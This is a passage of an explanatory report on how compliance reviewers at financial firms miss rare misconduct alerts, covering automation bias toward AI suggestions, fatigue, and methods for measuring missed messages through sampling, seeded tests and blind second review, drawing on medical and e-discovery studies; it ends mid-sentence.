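A good reviewer checks the most likely innocent explanation against facts outside the message before closing an alert. Reviewers often fail to do this because relevant alerts are rare, software has already suggested an answer, or they are tired or short of time. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from laboratories and hospitals, not surveillance teams. The best-supported remedies change what reviewers see, for instance by mixing known examples of misconduct into their work, while making reviewers slow down has achieved much less.

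### One alert, step by step

Suppose an equity salesperson at a broker-dealer writes to a fund manager at 10:42 on a Tuesday: "I'd be lighter in Norvale by tomorrow. Ring you in five." Norvale is an invented listed company. A classifier flags the message, and a reviewer opens the alert.

1. Read the original message, including any attachments and edits. The salesperson is advising a client to sell some shares by a deadline and is moving the conversation to the phone. Both are ordinary in sales, so the words alone decide nothing.
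2. Read the conversation around it, from where the subject first comes up to where it ends. On Monday the client asked for the salesperson's view of Norvale and got no answer. At 11:03 on Tuesday the client wrote "done, thanks".
3. Check the sender's role and the trades. The salesperson talks to the firm's research analysts every day, and the client sold 40,000 Norvale shares through the firm at 10:58.
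4. Look for an innocent explanation and test it. The firm's analysts downgraded Norvale that Tuesday, and passing on published research is part of a salesperson's job. But the firm published the downgrade at 14:05, more than three hours after the message. Norvale was also due to report results on Wednesday, so the salesperson may simply have thought the shares risky. The reviewer cannot rule that out, although the salesperson gave no other client the same advice.
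5. Decide whether someone more senior should investigate. The reviewer does not have to decide whether the salesperson broke a rule. A client may have traded on an unpublished downgrade, which is enough to escalate.
6. Write the reason. For example: "Advice to sell at 10:42, client sold at 10:58, our downgrade published at 14:05. Possible leak of research. Upcoming results are an alternative explanation."
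7. Escalate the alert with the conversation and trade records attached. The reviewer should not question the salesperson first, because that could give the salesperson time to agree a story with the client. The investigator can listen to the phone call.

This might take ten minutes. Many alerts need far less, because the reviewer can confirm the innocent explanation at once.

A reviewer with two minutes might read only an AI summary: "Salesperson discusses Norvale with client. Firm downgraded Norvale today." The reviewer sees that the dates match, writes "published research" and closes the alert. The summary is accurate and the reason sounds sensible, but the reviewer never compared the times. The same decision would have been right if the firm had published the downgrade at 9:00.

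### Rare messages are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) made the effect widely known with *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, an experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

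Detection can fall much further when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the invented firm's classifier queue, 1.5% of alerts are relevant, but a particular kind of misconduct can be much rarer. For example, if 3 of the 10,000 alerts concern leaked research, they make up 0.03% of the queue.

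Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell targets apart from their willingness to report one:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of targets the person reports, F is the share of harmless items the person wrongly reports, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher criterion means the person needs more evidence before reporting an item. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. They could still recognise targets but had become more reluctant to report them.

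A shift like this can look like an improvement. Suppose the invented firm's reviewers escalate 80% of relevant alerts and 0.5% of harmless ones. With the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion, they might escalate 70% of relevant alerts and 0.19% of harmless ones. Each month they would send investigators about 19 harmless cases instead of 49, but only 105 relevant ones instead of 120. The investigators would probably notice the drop in harmless cases before anyone noticed the 15 missing relevant ones.

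Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared how 60 people searched when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

The effect probably applies to reading messages, but its size is uncertain. Sawyer and Hancock tested it by giving participants 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Participants did worst when attacks were rarest. The security company Kaspersky notes that the sample was only 33 people, all students. At the 1% rate, each participant would have seen about three attacks.

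Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists, so experience alone is unlikely to protect surveillance reviewers. But smaller studies in their analysis tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Few tested prevalence below 1%.

The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right, perhaps because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count milder cases as targets. Surveillance reviewers sort messages by meaning and seldom learn whether they were right, so they could start escalating trivial remarks instead of missing serious ones. A team can find out which is happening only by testing its own reviewers.

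### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In surveillance, the riskier suggestion is usually to close an alert. Reviewers already know that most alerts are false, so a suggestion to close one confirms what they expect.

Training in AI does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Those who received sound recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

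Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

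People may also not notice when a system becomes less accurate. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to zero in the last ten. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Similarly, if traders adopt new slang that makes alert-closing software less accurate, a surveillance team could keep trusting it.

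These medical results may overstate the problem for surveillance. The experimenters planted many more errors than a usable product would make, and no real patients were at risk. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks from their own work, as did three others that found only weak evidence. But a tool that is nearly always right may give reviewers fewer reasons to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

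### Fatigue

The evidence that reviewers make worse decisions as the day goes on is mixed. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them about healthcare. A finance study among them analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that analysts became less accurate, and relied more on shortcuts, after issuing many forecasts in a day. Forecasting is desk work that requires judgement, so it resembles surveillance more closely than most medical tasks do.

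Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for decision fatigue in professionals who assess callers to a national medical advice line and found no evidence of it. They also point out that most studies supporting decision fatigue look for patterns in past records without registering predictions in advance. Such patterns can have other causes. For example, reviewers who leave the hardest alerts until the afternoon will make more mistakes then, even if they are not tired.

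A firm can cheaply test whether reviewers miss more relevant alerts late in a shift by assigning alerts in random order and having experienced investigators re-read a sample from each hour. If reviewers miss more in the last two hours, the firm has a reason to shorten their time on the queue.

### Reading a summary instead of the message

An AI summary saves time by leaving things out, but it may leave out the detail that matters. In the Norvale alert, that detail was the time of day. A summary can also turn "I'd be lighter" into "discussed the position", which removes the advice to sell. The reviewer can't notice either omission without opening the original.

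There is little direct evidence on how often this leads reviewers to the wrong decision. In *HateBuffer*, Park et al. (2025) studied a related change, in which software modified hateful posts to protect moderators from distress. They suggest that modified text can slow moderators down in a useful way and make them more thoughtful. This benefit may not carry over to surveillance summaries, which shorten conversations to save time.

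The experiments on automation bias are probably a better guide, because a summary often implies a conclusion. A cautious firm would use summaries to help reviewers navigate long conversations, and require them to read the flagged message and the lines around it before closing the alert. It could also link each statement in the summary to the original text.

### What FINRA's filing data show about human approval

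FINRA's filing data are the largest published check on human approval in this industry. FINRA's staff check each filing against the content standards after a principal has approved it. FINRA published these results for 2023 to 2025:

| Retail communications filed | Number | Share found noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use, all | 4,501 | 24% |
| Before first use, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
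| Before first use, with funds' own rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
| After first use | 172,898 | 10% |

Principals had therefore approved roughly 18,000 communications that FINRA's staff later found noncompliant. Investors could already have seen those filed after first use.

New firms account for most of the high noncompliance rate among pre-use filings. They made 29% of these filings but about 82% of the noncompliant ones. Without them, the rate falls to about 6%, which is lower than the rate for communications filed after first use. Inexperienced principals may explain part of the difference, but new firms may also write worse drafts.

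The data do not show how many faults the principals caught. If 10 of every 100 filings are noncompliant, the principals might have started with 40 faulty drafts and corrected 30, or started with 11 and corrected one. To tell these two cases apart, FINRA would need a comparison group of communications that no principal had approved.

The filings are also a selected group. FINRA requires them mainly from new firms and for certain products, and a few firms file most of them. The 593 firms averaged 299 filings each, but the median was eight. FINRA does not report how serious the faults were, so a missing disclosure and an invented investment return could count equally. Principals also check finished marketing material rather than searching a queue of mostly harmless chats, as surveillance reviewers do. The figures are good evidence that a principal's signature does not guarantee compliance, but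 weak evidence of how often reviewers miss relevant alerts.

### Deciding before seeing the software's view

A firm can hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) is the closest experimental study to surveillance because it involved judging written statements. In the first of its two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony and judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong in the last of three cases. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before making their own judgement.

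*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which committing to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a 373-participant study of decisions about violence risk in psychiatry, in which three methods of forcing people to think for themselves all failed.

In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, half the participants classified each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout, but many participants then changed correct answers to match the AI's. On the last ten recordings, this group's final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI.

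A firm that uses this method should therefore keep a record of the reviewer's first decision. If a reviewer first decides to escalate an alert but changes to "close" after seeing the AI's assessment, a second person could read the alert. Deciding twice takes longer, so it makes most sense for alerts about serious harm.

Warnings tied to a specific case may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The method depends on the other models detecting the error, and they may have the same weaknesses as the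 first model.

Explanations help mainly when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. For the Norvale alert, a link to the research note and its publication time would help more than three paragraphs on why the message looks routine.

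### Requiring a reason

Reviewers may avoid a decision if it is the only one they have to explain. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group rejected fewer figures than the other half, both wrong and correct, so it missed more errors but its overall accuracy was no worse.

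In surveillance, wrongly closing an alert is more serious than wrongly escalating one. If escalating an alert requires a long form and closing it takes one click, reviewers have a reason to close doubtful alerts. The firm should make closing at least as much work as escalating, for example by asking which innocent explanation the reviewer checked and how. Beck and colleagues asked for a corrected figure, not a written reason, so their experiment supports this only indirectly.

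They also offered half the participants a chance to win a bonus for accuracy, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%, so a larger one might work better.

### Workload limits, delays and rotation

A workload limit makes sense even if fatigue is a minor problem. A reviewer who must clear 240 alerts in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is not enough time to compare the times in the Norvale alert. The limit should depend on the checks each type of alert needs, since a reviewer might easily clear 240 newsletter alerts but find 50 alerts about confidential deals too many.

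Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several attempts to make people search more thoroughly. A compulsory delay before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Splitting each image into two parts did not reduce it, and neither did showing people which areas they had not yet looked at. Filming participants improved their overall detection, but the effect remained. A firm that makes reviewers keep each alert open for two minutes may therefore lengthen reviews without improving them.

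There is little direct evidence that rotating reviewers helps. If wandering attention causes many misses, changing tasks during the day might help, but a reviewer who moved to a different desk every month would lose the benefit of knowing the previous desk's clients and jargon. It would be safer to alternate alert review with investigations or testing while keeping the reviewer on the same part of the business.

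### Second readers

Whether a second reader helps depends partly on how the firm combines the two decisions. Suppose each reader escalates 80% of relevant alerts and their mistakes are independent. If either reader can escalate an alert, they catch 1 − 0.2², or 96%. If three readers vote and the majority decides, they catch about 90%.

Majority voting misses even more relevant items when individual readers miss more than half of them. If each reader has probability p of catching a relevant item, a majority of three catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 45% this is about 43%, while letting either of two readers escalate would catch 70%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real data in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. When 10% of blood-cell images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous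 images, and majority votes of seven students missed even more.

Two readers tend to miss the same alerts, which reduces the gain from adding a second reader. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which pairs of searchers did not find rare targets more often than single searchers, although Becker and colleagues cite another in which a second reader did help. Letting either reader escalate also nearly doubles the number of harmless cases that reach investigators. A firm should therefore use second readers for its most harmful categories and hide the first reader's decision from the second.

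Several readers may catch more if each gives a probability instead of a yes or no. In a second experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people on a medical labelling platform labelled images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. When the images with known answers had the same 20% share, nine people's yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine probabilities, and correcting them for each person's and the group's tendency to guess too low, cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. To copy this, a firm would need enough alerts with known answers to calculate the correction.

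### Specialist training

General awareness training has a poor record. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month randomised experiment with 19,500 health-system employees, in which two kinds of training did little to stop employees falling for fake emails. Those employees were reading their own mail while doing other work, so trained reviewers might do better. Even so, an annual video about insider trading is unlikely to be enough training for them.

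Specialist knowledge looks more useful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of errors in which the AI had mistyped a number, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for choosing the number. The rules were on the screen, so access to a policy did not ensure that people could apply it. A reviewer who has worked through past cases of leaked research is more likely to think to check when the Norvale downgrade came out. The experiment did not test training, though, and the mammogram study suggests that even people with long experience make many errors.

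In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected correct figures more often. A firm might assign sceptical reviewers to check samples of alerts that software has closed.

### Feedback and known examples

How much reviewers benefit from learning how their cases turned out depends on the kind of feedback. If the firm confirms every correct closure, reviewers mostly learn that alerts are harmless, which may make them more reluctant to escalate. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from feedback summaries given after a block of work, but all the evidence on such summaries came from one publication.

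Feedback works better when it includes a higher proportion of relevant cases than the real queue does. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, half or all of which contained the letter, raised detection in the original 250 without increasing false alarms. Later experiments suggested that people searched better because targets seemed more common. The benefit was mostly limited to targets resembling the added ones.

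Epping and colleagues found a similar benefit in paid work. When half of the images with known answers, rather than 20%, showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer such cells in the rest of their work but raised more false alarms.

A surveillance team could add known examples of misconduct to the review queue and explain the correct answer to reviewers after each one. The examples should cover many kinds of misconduct, because practice on messages that promise returns may not help reviewers spot leaked research. The team can also use these examples to measure how much reviewers miss. The main drawback is that reviewers will escalate more harmless messages, so the firm should give investigators time to handle them.

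Some experimenters have reduced misses by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. A firm should not copy this, because doing so would mislead its staff and could put false errors into their performance records.

### Independence from the business

The case for having independent reviewers rests more on experience and common sense than on experiments. In the JPMorgan case, senior supervisors used the same unapproved channels as their staff, so they had little reason to look for the problem. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the fund manager's trading might be too ready to accept that the Norvale message was about upcoming results.

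But independent reviewers usually know less about the business. A compliance analyst may not realise that a salesperson rarely comments on a stock before its results, while the sales manager would know at once. The analyst can ask the manager about normal practice on the desk, without revealing whose message it is, and still make the decision. If the desk is so small that even this question could identify the salesperson, the analyst should escalate first and leave the question to the investigator.

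## Testing detectors and reviewers for missed messages

To find out what its surveillance misses, a firm has to read messages it would otherwise have left alone, or give reviewers test messages whose correct answer it already knows. It can sample unflagged messages and alerts that software has closed, plant test ("seeded") messages in the review queue, and have a second person review alerts without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Each method checks a different point at which a relevant message can be missed. Because relevant messages are so rare, a test that finds no misses is usually much weaker evidence than it seems.

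### Why the queue cannot show what was missed

Suppose the invented firm's reviewers escalate 120 relevant alerts in a month. If the queue held 150 relevant alerts, they recognised 80% of them. If it held 300, they recognised 40%. The firm's records would look much the same in both cases, with 120 good escalations and thousands of alerts marked "no issue". The firm cannot rely on those "no issue" decisions to tell the two cases apart, because it needs to check whether they were correct. A low escalation rate is also ambiguous, since honest staff, a noisy detector or reviewers who close nearly everything could all produce one.

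*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in legal documents drafted by AI. A reader can check the citations in a document, but has to redo the work to find one that is missing. Surveillance is easier to test than drafting because the archive is a fixed set of messages, so the firm can review a small random sample again and estimate how many messages were missed in the rest.

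### Sampling unflagged messages

The firm draws a random sample from the messages its detector did not flag in a given period. Experienced reviewers read each one with the surrounding conversation and count the relevant ones. Then:

estimated missed messages = unflagged messages × (relevant messages in sample ÷ sample size)

detector's recall = relevant alerts ÷ (relevant alerts + estimated missed messages)

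The invented firm's classifier leaves 990,000 messages unflagged each month, and 50 of them are relevant. Those 50 are about 0.005% of the unflagged messages but 25% of all the firm's relevant messages. In the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), a collection of articles on legal document review, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn against confusing these two percentages. In their example, 5% of the discarded documents are relevant, but the review has found only 55% of the relevant documents.

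A sample of 3,000 unflagged messages would take 100 hours to read at two minutes each, and about 86% of the time it would contain nothing relevant. A clean sample still gives an upper limit on what the detector missed. If a share p of the messages is relevant, the chance that n random messages are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple approximation, known as the rule of three:

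95% upper limit on the share of relevant messages ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 messages, the limit is 0.1%, or 990 missed messages. With 150 relevant alerts, the detector's recall could therefore be from 13% to 100%.

To rule out more than 50 missed messages, the firm would need a clean sample of about 59,400 messages. Reading them would take 1,980 hours, about six times what the firm spends on its alerts. The sample probably wouldn't be clean, because if the detector had missed 50 messages, about three of them would be in it.

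Measuring recall precisely takes even more reading. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that the sample needed grows in inverse proportion to prevalence. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents. At the invented firm's prevalence of 0.02%, a random sample would need about 1.9 million messages, nearly two months of traffic, to contain that many.

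Small samples can still detect large failures. If the detector had missed only 50 messages, a sample of 3,000 would contain two or more of them about 1% of the time. A firm that finds two should therefore assume the detector is missing far more than 50 and investigate. Even one is worth following up by searching the archive for similar wording. The firm can pool its monthly samples, but reaching 59,400 messages would take about 20 months, and by then the staff, their slang and the detector would all have changed.

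### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

A firm can get more from the same reading time by taking more of its sample from riskier messages. The invented firm's results at a lower threshold show that 30 of its 50 missed messages are among the 30,000 that score just below the current threshold. The other 20 are among the remaining 960,000.

| Unflagged messages | Number | Relevant | Sample | Relevant messages expected in sample | Messages each sampled one represents |
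|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 30,000 | 30 | 2,000 | 2 | 15 |
| All others | 960,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 960 |

This sample also contains 3,000 messages, but it has about an 88% chance of including at least one relevant message, compared with 14% for a simple random sample.

The firm must then weight the results back, because it read one in 15 messages from one group and one in 960 from the other:

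estimated missed messages = sum over groups of (messages in group × relevant messages in sample ÷ sample size)

If reviewers find two relevant messages just below the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 30 relevant messages (30,000 × 2 ÷ 2,000). Without weighting, the firm would apply the rate of two in 3,000 to all 990,000 messages and get 660.

The weighted estimate of 30 is below the true 50 because the sample found none of the 20 relevant messages in the larger group. Even if a sample of 1,000 from that group contains no relevant messages, the group could still contain up to 2,880 missed ones. New slang is also likely to end up in this low-scoring group because the classifier wasn't trained on it, so the firm should always sample some of these messages. It can also use criteria other than the detector's score to choose risky groups to sample, such as whether the sender is working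 on a confidential deal.

### Sampling automatically closed alerts

Relevant messages are more common among alerts than among unflagged messages, so this test needs less reading. The firm takes a random sample of the alerts that its software closed and has investigators decide them afresh, without seeing the software's reasons. If the software closed N alerts, k of them relevant, the chance that a sample of n contains none of the relevant ones is approximately:

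P(nothing found) ≈ (1 − n ÷ N)ᵏ

The invented firm's software closes 8,000 alerts a month, including 15 relevant ones. Investigators need about 17 hours to read a sample of 500, and even if they make no mistakes, they will find no relevant alerts about 38% of the time. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 500 shows only that the software probably closed no more than 48 relevant alerts, over three times the true number. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the firm would need to read about 1,450 alerts. Three monthly samples of 500 would give nearly the same chance, provided neither the software nor the messages changed over the three months.

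A firm must not keep drawing samples until it gets a clean one. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that this biases the result, because the process tends to stop when chance has made the software look good. At the invented firm, the chance of getting a clean sample rises from 38% with one attempt to 76% with three, although the software hasn't improved. The firm should fix the sample size and pass mark in advance and report every sample it draws.

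### Seeded messages

A firm can measure how many relevant alerts reviewers recognise by seeding their queue with test messages. An investigator adapts past cases or writes new ones, and gives each a believable conversation and trading record. Reviewers should know that the firm does this, but not which messages are tests. Some tests should be harmless messages that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who escalated everything would get a perfect score. Each test message also needs a hidden label so that the firm can stop an investigation into something that never happened.

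Suppose reviewers escalate 82 of 100 relevant seeded messages. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a percentage, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.82, n is 100, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, so the interval runs from roughly 73% to 88%. It includes the 80% assumed for the invented firm but falls just short of the 88.9% that reviewers would need to make up for automatic closure. With 400 seeded messages and the same score, the interval would narrow to about 78% to 85%.

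The formula accounts only for random sampling error, and an unrepresentative set of test messages can cause larger errors. Suppose the reviewers caught 63 of 70 blatant examples and 19 of 30 subtle ones, or 82% overall. If 70% of the real relevant alerts are subtle, the reviewers would recognise only about 71% of them. The firm should therefore report results by difficulty and type of misconduct, and weight them to match the mix of real cases as far as it is known.

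Scores are also too high if reviewers can spot the tests. A seeded message might come from an employee with no earlier messages, mention a client with no account, or arrive on the first Monday of every month. After a trial, the firm can check this by asking reviewers to guess which messages were tests. If they do much better than chance, the score mostly reflects their skill at spotting tests. Even well-disguised tests can raise the score by making misconduct seem more common, as described earlier, so reviewers may do worse when the seeding stops.

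The firm can also put seeded messages through the detector to measure recall for the detector alone and for the detector and reviewers together. But seeded messages test only the kinds of misconduct that their writer thought of, so they cannot replace random samples.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person reviews the same alerts without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. The second reviewer should see the original messages, because an AI summary that misled the first reviewer could mislead the second too. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that the second reviewer afterwards see the first decision wherever the two conflict and be allowed to change their mind, with the firm logging every change. In a surveillance team, an investigator could then settle the remaining disagreements.

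If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, the firm can estimate how much the first one misses:

first reviewer's recall ≈ relevant alerts both escalated ÷ relevant alerts the second escalated

Suppose two people at the invented firm review the 2,000 alerts left after automatic closure, 135 of which are relevant. The first escalates 108 of the relevant alerts, the second escalates 105, and 90 are on both lists. The formula estimates the first reviewer's recall as 90 ÷ 105, or 86%, but the true figure is 108 ÷ 135, or 80%. The estimate is too high because both reviewers missed many of the same difficult alerts, so a firm should treat it as a best case.

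Simple agreement is a poor measure when relevant alerts are rare. If two reviewers each escalate 20 of 1,000 alerts and have none in common, they still agree on 960, or 96%. Two other measures reveal the problem:

overlap = alerts both escalated ÷ alerts either escalated

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Overlap and kappa both have a maximum of 1. In this example, overlap is 0 and kappa is slightly below 0, so the reviewers agree no more than chance would predict.

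Firms need to test reviewers even when samples of unflagged messages look good. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by ACEDS, an association of legal document-review specialists, gives an example with 5 million documents. Sampling only the unread documents puts recall at 76%. Adding samples of what reviewers had read shows that they rejected 300,000 relevant documents, and recall falls to 37%. Its author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but some judges have agreed. In 2025 a US court hearing a case about insulin prices refused to let a defendant sample only its unread documents.

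The results of the separate tests combine by multiplication:

overall recall = detector's recall × share of relevant alerts not closed by software × reviewers' recognition rate

For the invented firm, this is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 54%. The firm should report the uncertainty in each figure, because a single total would look precise and hide how little the firm can conclude from the unflagged sample.

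### What legal document review has measured

A party to a US lawsuit must search its files for documents relevant to the other side's requests. Researchers have often checked the results, producing decades of evidence on how reliably people read business documents. The figures may not apply to surveillance, because lawyers usually look for a topic rather than misconduct, and relevant documents are much more common in litigation. But they give reason to doubt that human reading is a reliable standard.

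The oldest of these studies, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), is relevant to surveillance teams that rely on word lists. It tested searches of about 350,000 pages from a lawsuit over a train that failed to stop at the end of its line, and estimated recall by sampling and blind evaluation. The searchers believed they had found over 75% of the relevant documents but had found under 20% (Blair, 1986, *Full Text Retrieval*). One side's documents referred to the crash as an "accident" and the other's as "the unfortunate incident", and the searchers could not think of every variation.

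Reading every document does not produce consistent answers either. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) examined a review that Verizon had carried out for the US Department of Justice, in which 225 lawyers spent four months on 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two new teams each re-read the same 5,000 documents without seeing the original decisions. They agreed with the original review on 76% and 72% of documents, and with each other on 70%, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.24. Of the 488 documents the first lawyers had marked relevant, one new team also marked 49% relevant and the other 54%.

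Two computer systems agreed with the original review on about 83% of documents, but this doesn't establish that they were more accurate than the new teams. The systems found 46% and 53% of the originally relevant documents, about the same share as the teams did. They agreed with the original review more often because they marked fewer other documents relevant. One system had also learned partly from the new teams' decisions. Roitblat and colleagues did not think anyone could say which documents were truly relevant.

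In 2011 Grossman and Cormack compared computer-assisted review with exhaustive manual review. Ahmadia and colleagues report that the human assessors in that study missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. The computer-assisted reviews covered 569,034 emails, and their results ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision. Between 0.3% and 1.5% of the emails were relevant, depending on the topic. That prevalence is closer to what surveillance teams face than the prevalence in most legal studies, but it is still at least 15 times the invented firm's.

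Careful briefing reduces disagreement between reviewers but does not eliminate it. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, observed experienced barristers in an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurer. Pairs of barristers received the same briefing and shared 10% of their documents. They agreed on 56% to 97% of these, depending on the category. Solicitors who knew the case well checked five of the reviews and disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. Many disagreements were serious. In one category, the two readers were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale for over 20% of documents.

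The same project shows why people who test a review should not know where their sample comes from. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared an independent reviewer's blind check of samples with a commercial supplier's test, which used only unread documents. For one category, the fuller test put recall at 43%, while the supplier's test put it at 67% with one set of readers and 93% with another. Harbison and colleagues suggest that people who know they are reading discarded documents apply a stricter standard, since every relevant document they find makes the review look worse. A surveillance team can avoid this by mixing unflagged messages, closed alerts and escalated alerts in a single sample.

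### Language models compared with lawyers

Language models often beat lawyers in the newer comparisons, though the tasks differ from surveillance. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) tested both on approving legal invoices. The best models were right on 92% of invoices, while experienced lawyers reached at most 72%. Explicit billing rules probably make invoices easier to check than a trader's hints.

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave tested Relativity's aiR, a document-review tool then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 1,600 documents from a closed regulatory case. Their article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy reports recall of 83.9% and precision of 84.7%. Including documents classified as borderline raised recall to 96.2% but cut precision to 58.4%. Two lawyers who had led the original review decided the correct answers for separate parts of the sample, so the test did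 not measure how often they would have disagreed. About 35% of the documents were relevant. Precision would be far lower in a surveillance archive, where relevant messages are much rarer.

The tool did much worse when the answer depended on information outside the text. For one topic limited to 2023, it found all the relevant documents but its precision was only 18%, because it could not use the documents' dates. A surveillance tool with the same limitation could not have compared the times in the Norvale alert.

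A second Redgrave study, released in June 2026, is closer to surveillance because reviewers had to judge whether documents showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for drug-marketing and controlled-substance laws. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, a set that Keeling's *Results Are In* describes as deliberately difficult. One review used aiR. The other used 24 people working with active learning, in which a classifier learns from reviewers' decisions and chooses what they read next. An expert then read 1,000 random documents blind and marked 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's decisions, aiR had 87.7% recall (95% interval 78% to 94%) and 28.6% precision, while the people and classifier had 64.4% recall (52% to 75%) and 39.2% precision.

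Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the aiR review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the human team's review took 1,123 hours. The human team's own test had put its recall at 100% because it sampled only documents that the classifier had set aside, and so missed the many relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected.

### Disputes over the correct answer

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the Redgrave data and rejected the headline comparison. The 64.4% counted only documents that both the classifier and a human reviewer had selected, while the 87.7% counted everything aiR selected. Treating both tools the same way reverses the result:

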